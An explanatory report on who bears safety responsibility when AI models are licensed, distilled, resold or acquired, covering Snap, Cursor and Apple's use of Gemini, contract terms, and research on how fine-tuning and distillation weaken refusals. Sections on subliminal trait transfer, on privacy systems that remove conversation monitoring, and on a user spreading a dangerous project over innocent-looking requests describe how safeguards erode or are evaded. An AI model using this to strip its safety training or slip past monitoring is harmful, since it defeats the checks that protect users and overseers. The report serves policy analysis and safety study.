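# Who is responsible for safety when AI models are licensed, acquihired or white-labelled

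## What kinds of deal separate the company that makes a model from the company that runs it?

The company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model is often not the one whose name is on the product. Developers rent out access to their models, license them to other companies, publish them for anyone to download, or sell the whole business. Each arrangement changes which company can monitor the model, modify it or switch it off, and therefore which can keep it from doing harm. Lawmakers, courts and the companies are still working out who should be responsible for preventing harm.

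The messaging app Snapchat, for example, has a built-in assistant called My AI. Users see only the name of Snap, the app's owner, but other companies trained the models that write the assistant's replies. My AI relied on OpenAI's GPT models alone until September 2024, when Snap added Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'*. Snap reaches Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's service for renting out models (Google Cloud, 2024). The assistant's name did not change. Snap has also added its own protections. A review by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for families, *My AI*, describes a "time-out" for abusive users, warnings that replies may be wrong or harmful, and a setting that lets parents limit a teenager's access.

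### Who does what

Five roles recur in these deals. The developer trained the model. The host is the company whose computers run it. A licensee has a contractual right to use, host, modify or resell a model it did not train. A licensee that alters the model is also a modifier. The deployer offers the model to users or uses it in its own operations. In the Snapchat case, Snap is the licensee and deployer, while Google is the developer and host of Gemini. Google is also the deployer in its own Gemini app.

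The roles can also be split among three companies, as they were with the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, made by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI's platform under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Moonshot was the developer, Fireworks was the host, and Cursor was the modifier and deployer.

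Users rarely think about the host, and sometimes they cannot find out who it is. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that relays requests to models on many companies' computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the model's provider stayed anonymous and kept every prompt.

Papers on the subject divide the AI supply chain differently. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software trade association BSA, places an "integrator", the company that builds a model into an application, between the developer and the deployer. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds a "fine-tuner", who alters the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model and "user" for the bank or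 other firm that uses it, but under the EU AI Act the bank is the deployer. Two people who agree that "the deployer" should be responsible for something may therefore mean different companies.

The roles matter because each gives a company different knowledge. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations and how they are known to fail, but not how customers will use them. The companies that customise models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. The company at the end of the chain understands its own purposes best, but may never hear of a fault that a company further up has already found. Companies may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's, so nobody could have found them by examining either part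 alone.

BSA gives much the same account of which company knows what. Its conclusion that duties should fit each company's role deserves more caution, because its members are among the companies that would have those duties. Microsoft funded the research by Reed and colleagues.

### What changes hands

Deals differ mainly in who has the weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training and that together make up the model. Weights can be copied like any other data. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them in 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A company that has the weights and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model without contacting the developer. Without the weights, it can only send requests to a company that has them and read the responses.

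Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change its behaviour. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes an extensive case. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, and continued its training on a large body of data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each coding problem several times in a close imitation of a Cursor session, and training adjusted the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The scores reflected correctness as well as coding style and how the model communicates. This second stage adjusted all the weights, so Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2.5 are evidence about different weights from the ones Cursor's customers use. How much a company must alter a model to become a developer in its own right is an open question, which Teichmann counts among the significant grey areas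 of the EU AI Act.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it requires no access to the other model's weights. A company sends many requests to an existing model and trains its own model to imitate the replies. The new model gains some of the existing model's abilities but has its own weights, which the company that trained it holds.

### The deals, from least given up to most

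A developer gives up the least control when it sells access through an API (application programming interface). The deployer's software sends each message to servers the developer controls, which run the model and send back a reply. The developer can replace or retire the model for every customer at once. It can also read the traffic, unless it has promised not to. Cursor has relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both companies. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives this dependence as a reason for Cursor to build its own model.

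A cloud platform can also resell a developer's model. The developer lets the platform run a copy, and the platform rents it to customers who already rent its computers. Their agreement determines whether the developer still sees any conversations. Snap's use of Gemini on Vertex AI is a special case, because Google owns both the platform and the model. Moonshot tries to keep some control over resale even though anyone can download Kimi K3. Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. That covers almost every cloud platform that resells models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

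A bank that cannot let customer data leave its own systems may prefer to license a model's weights and run them on its own machines. The developer then sees none of the conversations, and a correction takes effect only when the bank installs it. The developer's remaining control comes mostly from the contract. It can end the licence, but that does not delete the bank's copy of the weights.

A licence to train on a model's outputs gives away more than the bank's deal in one respect, because the licensee ends up with a new model that the developer has never held and may never have tested. The deal looks more cautious than the bank's because the developer keeps the weights of the original model. Apple has a model family trained in this way, "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to an Apple executive quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's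 Gemini Assistant* (2026).

When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone may use them under another brand. Selling another company's model under one's own brand is called white-labelling, and it can leave customers unaware of where the model came from. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi but did not name Kimi in its launch post, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. For Kimi K3, Moonshot requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Products that use the model through a host Moonshot has certified are exempt. Moonshot cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

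In a licence-and-hire deal, or acquihire, a buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company, as Google did with the chatbot maker Character.AI in 2024. The startup can keep serving its users, but it loses many of the people who built the product.

In a full acquisition, the buyer takes over the developer and everything it owns, but not the other companies whose models it may have built on. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, on 14 August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor acknowledges on its website that it built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 weights as its predecessor, Composer 2, so SpaceX acquired a model whose original developer is still a separate company.

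The table gives the usual position under each deal. Contracts can move many of the entries.

| Deal | Who holds the weights | Who can see the conversations | Who can update or withdraw the model | Who owns the product's brand | Who employs the people who know the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Developer | Deployer, and the developer within agreed limits | Developer | Deployer | Developer |
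| Resale through a cloud platform | Developer and platform | Deployer, and the platform within agreed limits; the developer only by agreement | Developer and platform together | Deployer | Developer |
| Licence to run weights on the licensee's machines | Developer and licensee | Licensee | Licensee; the developer can supply updates or end the licence | Usually the licensee | Developer |
| Licence to train on outputs | Developer holds the old model, licensee the new one | Licensee, for the new model | Licensee, for the new model | Licensee | Developer for the old model, licensee for the new one |
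| Open weights under another brand | Anyone who downloads them | Deployer and its host | Deployer and its host; the developer cannot recall copies | Deployer, sometimes with a duty to show the model's name | Developer for the original, modifier for the changes |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Startup, and the buyer if the licence covers them | Startup, for its existing product | Startup, for its existing product | Startup | Largely the buyer |
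| Full acquisition | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, for as long as the staff stay |

The brand on a product doesn't reliably indicate what is in the other columns. Snap, for example, owns the name My AI and can see the chats, but it cannot retrain Gemini. The last column follows a different pattern from the rest. In the first three deals, control moves to platforms and licensees while the experts stay with the developer, who can at least answer a licensee's questions. In a licence-and-hire deal, the experts move, but the running product can stay where it was.

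### Three meanings of responsibility

A company can be responsible for a model because it is able in practice to prevent harm, because the law requires it to prevent harm, or because it must pay for harm that has happened. These responsibilities often fall to different companies.

The facts in the table determine what each company can do. Snap can suspend an abusive user or keep My AI away from younger teenagers, and Google can train Gemini to refuse a dangerous request, but neither can do the other's part. A host can stop a model from running on its machines, though it may not know what the model is doing.

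Legal duties come from statutes, regulators or contracts, and can fall on a company that cannot carry them out. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators have long assumed a firm understands and controls the technology it uses, and that this assumption fails when a bank must answer for a model whose faults only the developer knows. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but give companies further up the supply chain a share, based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Teichmann would allocate duties by control, foreseeability, capability and benefit. Benefit can conflict with the other three, because a deployer may earn most of the money from a model it cannot alter.

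The obligation to pay arises after the harm, through a court judgment, a settlement or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. It can fall on a company, such as an insurer, that had neither the ability nor the duty to prevent the harm. Companies also use contracts to try to avoid this obligation in advance. In the Kimi K3 licence, Moonshot AI supplies the model "as is" and disclaims liability for any claim that arises from its use. That term may protect Moonshot against a licensee who accepted it, but a third party injured by a K3-based product has not agreed to it.

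## Which safeguards travel with a model, and which stay behind?

A licensee that takes a copy of a model's weights also gets the behaviour that the developer trained into the model. It doesn't get the developer's filters and monitoring systems, which are separate programs on the developer's machines, or the people who handle emergencies, who work for the developer. The licensee has to replace these safeguards or go without them.

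### Where the safeguards sit

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to refuse dangerous requests and to answer in line with chosen values. These safeguards are part of the model's weights and travel with them. However, a licensee can accidentally weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, because this changes the weights.

The host's safeguards run outside the model. A filter, often a smaller model, checks each message before it reaches the main model, or each reply before it reaches the user, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. The host can also search its records for patterns of misuse that no single message would reveal, and ban the accounts behind them.

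The deployer builds other protections into the product. It writes the system prompt, which is a set of instructions included in every conversation. These can, for example, tell the model how to talk to young users. The deployer can also check users' ages or show a helpline number to someone in crisis. Snap's time-outs for abusive users are another such protection.

Because these safeguards can fail, companies also need people and procedures to investigate incidents, retest the model after each change and withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

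In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty controls that apply while a model is in use and found that fifteen rest on technology a major provider already runs commercially. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five. Ansari also assumes that the deployer cooperates, and adds that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. Moving the weights to another company's machines preserves the trained behaviour but leaves the platform's controls behind.

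### One message, two kinds of deal

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl tells a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, that she can't see the point of going on. The company behind the app rents its model from a developer and uses it through the developer's interface.

If the app has checked her age, it may have put her in a version for teenagers or refused her an account. It attaches the system prompt to her message and sends both to the developer's servers, where a filter may flag the message as a sign of self-harm. The model then replies, and its training should lead it to answer with care, urge her to talk to someone she trusts, and refuse to discuss methods. Another filter checks the reply, and the app can display a helpline number beside it. Later, the developer's monitoring may show that an unusual number of this app's conversations concern self-harm, and the developer's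 staff can raise this with the app's company or restrict its access.

Even in this arrangement, the developer doesn't know that the user is fifteen unless the app passes that on, and it probably cannot contact her, because its customer is the app company. The app company may know her age and history but have little idea what the developer's filters catch.

Now suppose the app company licenses the weights and runs them on its own machines. The age check, the system prompt and the helpline work as before. The model's reply should be just as careful, provided the company hasn't fine-tuned the model. But both of the developer's filters are gone, and the developer can no longer monitor the conversations, so only the app company can notice if users are in trouble.

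| Safeguard | Model rented through the developer's interface | Weights run by the licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and values | Developer maintains them | They travel with the weights; the licensee must retest after any fine-tuning |
| Filters on messages and replies | Developer runs them; the app can add its own | Missing until the licensee installs some |
| Misuse monitoring and bans | Developer watches the app's traffic; the app can ban individual users | Licensee alone |
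| System prompt, age checks, helplines | App company | App company, as before |
| Incident response and retesting | Developer for the model, app company for the product | Licensee, with whatever help the developer has agreed to give |
| Withdrawal of the model | Developer or app company | Licensee |

The filters are the easiest part to rebuild, because several companies publish models for this purpose. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for testing the safety of reasoning models, lists downloadable filter models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Some of the listed models let users define their own categories of risk, but those two don't, which could matter to the developer of a companion app who is worried about emotional dependence.

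Monitoring is harder to replace. A developer with thousands of customers can recognise misuse in one app because it has seen the same kind in another. A licensee sees only its own users and needs staff who know what to look for.

### How fine-tuning changes safety

Many licensees fine-tune the model they have licensed, and recent measurements show that this can weaken its refusals even when the training material is harmless. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada trained two small open models on two collections of everyday questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They tested 150 saved versions with 440 unsafe requests, and in every case the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original.

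In the same experiments, two training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. A company that tested just one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether a precaution had worked. The damage was much smaller when a model trained on its own answers to the same questions, so Fraser and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the new content rather than to the fine-tuning process itself.

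Results were more mixed in a larger study from the same institute. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and science questions, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety usually fell early in training and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, with one billion weights, was less safe on average than before. Two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before, and the fourth, which had started out fairly unsafe, improved.

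Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with an unsafe request. The later study mainly counted replies that Llama Guard classed as harmful, and it found that the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered an unsafe prompt with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so a bad score can mean that a model has become useless rather than dangerous.

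Fine-tuning by the licensee can also change how safe a model is. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Harmful advice made the models clearly more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had a far smaller effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models already in circulation with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The paper argues that safety tests should be mandatory when developing any medical model.

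The company that did the fine-tuning is the obvious one to run those tests, since it has the altered weights and knows what it trained them on. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing lost safety, takes the same view. But many companies use a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned and published. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), they must decide whether to deploy, block or patch the model while knowing only part of how it was made. *SafeTune* leaves open whether its repair advice works for such a model when no training records exist.

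Nearly all this evidence comes from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the Kimi model that Cursor retrained is more than a hundred times larger. Cursor can't infer from these results how much its training reduced the model's safety, if at all, but they are a good reason for it to measure the effect several times.

### Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's refusals?

A distilled model may inherit some of the original's safeguards, but nobody should count on it. In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its R1 model through a stage of safety training that used 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek then trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, and documented no safety training for these students.

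Tests of these students have had mixed results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distillation had weakened safety performance in every test, and concluded that the student needed further safety training. In Chinese, the distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) identified risky content slightly less accurately than the models they started from (74.0% against 76.2%), but gave harmful answers less often (3.1% against 5.6%).

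DeepSeek was trying to pass on R1's skill at reasoning, so a loss of safety is not very surprising. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on the refusals themselves. They collected about 28,000 prompts in ten languages designed to provoke unsafe answers, and trained three open models on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini. On 3,150 other prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1%, but the trained models did worse than before their training. Their rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama, though the change for Llama is small enough to be chance.

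The loss of safety most likely came from o1-mini's careful answers to sensitive questions, which came close to the edge of what is harmful instead of plainly refusing. By an automated count, these made up about a third of its replies, and when Zhang and colleagues removed them, the loss shrank or reversed. The student models seem to have learned to engage with dangerous subjects without learning the judgement that made o1-mini's answers safe. All three also became worse at school mathematics, so even distillation meant to add safety can weaken a model's other abilities.

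Safeguards can weaken even when the training material is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused harmful requests and had each learn ordinary tasks from a larger model in its own family. Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 12% to 40% on one test, and Gemma's rose from 16% to 51% on another. The increases depended heavily on how the training text was laid out, a detail few buyers would ask about. With a plainer layout, Gemma's rate reached only 19%, though Llama's still reached 30%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material, without the larger model, took Gemma's rate to 53%, so the larger model does not seem to have caused Gemma's increase.

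The safety of a distilled model can also depend on the condition of its teacher, the model it was trained to imitate. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found that students of an intact teacher stayed almost as safe as the teacher. In one family of models, 2% of the students' answers were unsafe, compared with 1% of the teacher's, and in another the figures were 6% and 4%. Students of a teacher with weakened safeguards could become much less safe, even though their training data was harmless. A licensee that checks its training data for dangerous content could miss this.

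Cloud and colleagues described the underlying effect, "subliminal learning", in a 2026 *Nature* paper. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, have it produce sequences of numbers, discard any output that hints at owls, and train a student model on the rest. The student can still pick up the teacher's preference. The teacher and student in these experiments start as the same model, and the effect may not occur between models built very differently.

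Developers can pass on a model's refusals if they design the training for that purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that transferred safety from a teacher model that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, to student models that still answered harmless requests normally. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that some teachers produced safer students than others, and the differences did not simply follow the teachers' size or ability. A company that licenses a model's outputs to train its own therefore has to test the student, because the teacher's safety record is weak evidence of the student's safety.

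### What Apple took from Google

The most prominent deal of this kind is between Apple and Google. In a joint statement published by Google (2026) on 12 January, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that nobody can read what users send to them.

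In June 2026 Apple described the result, a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the user's device, and two, one for text and one for images, run on Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute. Apple refined these four with Gemini's outputs. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud and handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software.

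Cloud Pro's relationship to Gemini is less clear. According to MacRumors, an Apple executive told reporters only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Stan (2026) went further in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, writing that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, which does not rule out a version made only for Apple. Apple also wrote that all its models "shared a common initial foundation", without saying whether Google had supplied any of it. Knowing how closely Apple's models are related to Gemini would help outsiders judge their safety, since hidden traits seem to pass most easily between closely related models.

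Apple controls most of the safeguards. It lists a taxonomy of sensitive content, further training to align the models in many languages, separate guardrail models for particular languages, and red teaming, in which native speakers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also controls the products, including Siri and the operating systems. Google influenced safety earlier, by training Gemini, whose outputs Apple's models learned from. For Cloud Pro, Google also supplies the machines.

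But Google can't use those machines as an ordinary host would. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices will trust only software it has cryptographically approved. Special hardware isolates each computation from the rest of the server. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) confirms that the system allows "no privileged runtime access", meaning that no administrator can get access while it is running. Apple wrote in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer, so the earliest users of the preview may not have had all of them.

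The companies have published much more about privacy than about how the models behave. Apple's June account compares the new models with the old ones in detail, including their speech quality, but gives no results from safety tests. Apple promised further evaluations in a technical report. None of the companies' accounts says whether Google filtered the outputs it supplied, tested the finished models, or must tell Apple about faults it later finds in Gemini. InfoQ (2026) also lists the financial terms, computing capacity and cloud regions as undisclosed. A figure of $1 billion a year has circulated, but AppleInsider noted that it was unconfirmed.

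### What privacy costs in monitoring

If the girl in the earlier example wrote to Siri and her message went to Private Cloud Compute, the servers would process it, reply and keep nothing. Apple promises that nobody, including Apple, can store or share the data. The original design, described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, prohibits any interface that would let even Apple's engineers bypass the protections. It also requires that error logs and server statistics come only from tools that don't undermine privacy.

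Some safeguards still work under these rules. The model can refuse requests, and a guardrail model can run inside the same protected system, read the message, and block a reply or add a helpline number without any person seeing it. But safeguards that depend on reviewing past conversations are lost. No employee can read the conversation afterwards, and no system can connect it with others from the same week. If a user spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests, the remaining safeguards can only assess each one separately. Apple could perhaps count how often its guardrails intervene, since its rules allow statistics, but a count wouldn't show what the guardrails had missed.

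Google is in an even weaker position. A developer normally learns from how people misuse its technology and uses that to train the next version, but Google doesn't learn this from Apple's users.

There are good reasons to accept this. A company can't leak, sell or hand over conversations it never kept, and a frightened teenager may write more honestly if she believes nobody is reading. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users in a way that monitoring model training does not, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. Google made a similar choice for its own products in November 2025, when it announced Private AI Compute, a comparable system for Gemini (Clarke, 2025, *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI*).

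Still, outsiders can check the system's security much more easily than the model's behaviour. Apple publishes the software for inspection and gives security researchers access to working servers. Ernst & Young audited Apple's controls over the system for the year to April 2026 against criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality (Apple, 2026). A system could meet all of these criteria while its model gave a suicidal teenager harmful advice. The audited year also ended before Apple announced the move into Google's cloud.

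When nobody monitors conversations, a company depends more on testing before release and on complaints afterward. Apple can do the testing itself, but complaints leave a serious gap, because the people who most need protection may be the least likely to complain, and someone who got the dangerous help he wanted won't complain.

### Correcting a model after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do about a model that turns out to be dangerous in use. It can block particular users, limit how many requests they send, switch off features or filter outputs, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The options short of a shutdown matter because shutting down can itself do harm if hospitals or emergency services have come to rely on the model. In one scenario, the developer discovers that people are using its model to run a destabilisation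 campaign against a small country, and cuts the hourly number of requests for everyone except customers it has already identified as critical to safety.

The developer in that scenario learns of the campaign from journalists, even though the traffic runs through its own interface. O'Brien and colleagues expect detection to be difficult in general, because a developer may have too much data to examine and capable attackers can evade its monitoring. They also warn that companies have reasons to delay a correction, since it costs money, damages their reputation and may send customers to a less careful competitor. They advise developers to prepare with a dedicated team, agreed triggers for action, fallback systems for customers and contracts that permit the restrictions.

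All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for models with published weights, and they urge developers to take care when a partner holds the weights. A company that runs its own copy may be slow to install a corrected version because it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests on the new weights.

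Distillation weakens the connection further, because a fix to the original model doesn't carry over to models distilled from it. Suppose Google discovered that Gemini gave dangerous advice about some medicine, and corrected it. Gemini's users would get the better answer as soon as Google updated its servers, but Apple's models would keep making the mistake if they had learned it. Apple would need to hear of the fault, check each of its five models and retrain any that had it. It could then replace the server models itself, but the two that run on people's devices would need an update on every device.

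## What do the contracts say about safety?

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model may have no duty to warn a licensee unless their contract creates one. Apple and Google have not published their contract, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the standard terms that ordinary business customers accept. Under those terms, the customer does most of the safety work on the product, the developer can cut off the customer's access, and neither can usually recover more than a year's fees from the other. The developers promise to cover some copyright lawsuits, but no lawsuits over injuries.

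These documents change often. This section uses the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* in force in late November 2026. Google Cloud (2025) last reorganised its main terms in October 2025, and its change log shows only adjustments to billing, product names and the range of services up to July 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain rules for particular products, and a separate services agreement contains the general rules. OpenAI replaced the May 2025 version of that agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which replace the standard terms and usually stay private.

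### The rules a customer accepts

A usage policy is the developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, and the contract makes it binding. Anthropic requires both the customer and the customer's users to follow its policy. Google Cloud has customers promise not to break its rules or let their users break them. These terms are flow-down clauses, which oblige a licensee to impose the developer's rules on people the developer has no contract with. Google's main terms also apply to a company that buys through an unaffiliated reseller. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, a customer must ensure that its users use AI products that Google hasn't fully released only for evaluation and testing.

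Suppose a boy uses a companion app built on Anthropic's Claude to write threats to a classmate. He has probably never seen Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's recourse is against the app company. If Anthropic notices the threats, which it may not, it can suspend the company's access. If the classmate sues Anthropic, the app company has to defend the case and pay. But the policy's ban on threats only restrains the boy if the app company has put it in its own terms and enforces it.

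A usage policy offers outsiders some protection against misuse, but none against harm from permitted use. For example, a companion app can follow every rule in the policy and still give a suicidal teenager a harmful answer.

The general terms require few specific safeguards in the product. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and where a person should review them. Customers must also warn users that factual statements may be false. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures or letting minors use its services without a parent's consent.

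OpenAI's terms of November 2026 go into more detail about Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's markers of its origin in place and require their own users to do the same. Customers must also get a person's consent before reproducing that person's voice. These terms are a good model for a flow-down clause because the customer knows exactly what it has to build, whereas most of the general terms leave the customer to work that out.

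In 2024, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, looked for stronger requirements in the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Six months earlier, it had recommended safeguards for companies that build on other companies' models. None of the six had made the changes it wanted, according to its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*. Its four priorities were a way for users to report problems, content-safety tools, standardised transparency reports, and documentation that helps deployers comply with their obligations.

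That review measured the companies against the think tank's own list, and it covered public policies, not private contracts or what the companies did in practice. It is also old. Still, the first item on the list remains largely absent from the general terms. Google requires customers to provide a public reporting channel if their main business is hosting other people's content or running a marketplace. OpenAI offers a reporting button for the custom chatbots that outsiders build inside ChatGPT. Neither measure requires an ordinary companion app to give its users a way to report a harmful reply.

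### What the developer promises in return

A warranty is a promise about a product, and a customer can claim damages if the promise is false. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and warrants only its authority to make the contract. Google Cloud also promises to comply with the laws that apply to it, and disclaims all other warranties. In May 2025, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. That might help a customer if a filter described in the documentation didn't work, but it would help much less if a model gave dangerous advice and the documentation had warned that models make mistakes.

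Under OpenAI's terms of November 2026, customers are also responsible for what a model does as an agent, meaning when it carries out tasks on someone's behalf. This includes any purchases it makes. Customers must supervise the agent in proportion to the possible consequences.

There is a fair argument for this, since the customer chose the use. But the clauses require the customer to judge whether that use is safe, while the developer keeps much of the evidence about the model's faults.

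Audit rights do little to close that gap. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI agreed to give a customer its latest independent audit reports once a year on request, but these covered security, and the customer had no right to inspect tests of how the models behave. Developers have more access to information about their customers. Google can look through a customer's applications and data while investigating a possible breach of its rules, and Anthropic can ask for information to verify who a customer is and what it is doing.

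The clauses on incidents are mostly about security too. All three companies require customers to report break-ins or unauthorised use. None of their general terms requires customers to report that the model has hurt someone, or requires the developer to warn customers about a dangerous fault it has found. If an app company learned that the model had given several teenagers dangerous advice, it could fix its own system prompt and tell no one, unless a statute required a report. The model would go on giving the advice in other apps. This is probably the worst omission in the contracts for safety, since it would take little to fix.

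Customers get more warning when a service is about to change or disappear. Google Cloud promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement, or changes an interface in a way that would break customers' software. The promise doesn't cover previews and has exceptions for legal requirements, serious security risks and heavy burdens. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to tell customers when an update materially reduced what a service could do, and to give them five business days from then to decide whether to leave. Anthropic's general terms include a promise of 30 days' notice of new prices or terms, but none about changes to a model.

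These promises protect the customer's software. Even if every function still works after an update, the model could be less careful when users mention self-harm, and it isn't clear that any of the clauses would apply. The app company would have to discover the change through its own tests.

### Switching a customer off

The power to suspend a customer is the strongest safety tool in these contracts, because the developer can use it without going to court. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, if the service is under attack, if the law requires it, or if serving the customer would become much more expensive. It accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses.

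Google Cloud normally asks the customer to correct a breach of its usage policy first, and may suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. It can act immediately to protect its systems, other customers or their users. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was the most gradual. OpenAI could ask the customer to remove an offending user, and could step in and remove the user if the customer was slow. It also promised reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow in a security emergency, and reserved the right to share information about abusive content afterwards if necessary to protect other people.

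Anthropic and Google can also end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, either party needed grounds to terminate, such as a serious breach that the other had not corrected within 30 days.

Suspension protects people the product might harm, as well as the developer's reputation. But these terms don't require anyone to keep the kind of fallback O'Brien and colleagues recommend. The users of a suspended companion app might therefore lose it overnight because of something a stranger did with it.

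The clause is also much weaker once the software has left the developer's computers. When a contract ends, OpenAI's customers must permanently delete any software that OpenAI let them install on their own machines, but OpenAI has to rely on them to do it.

### Who covers a lawsuit?

An indemnity usually covers the cost of defending a claim as well as any damages. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had promised customers some protection against intellectual property claims over AI outputs, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

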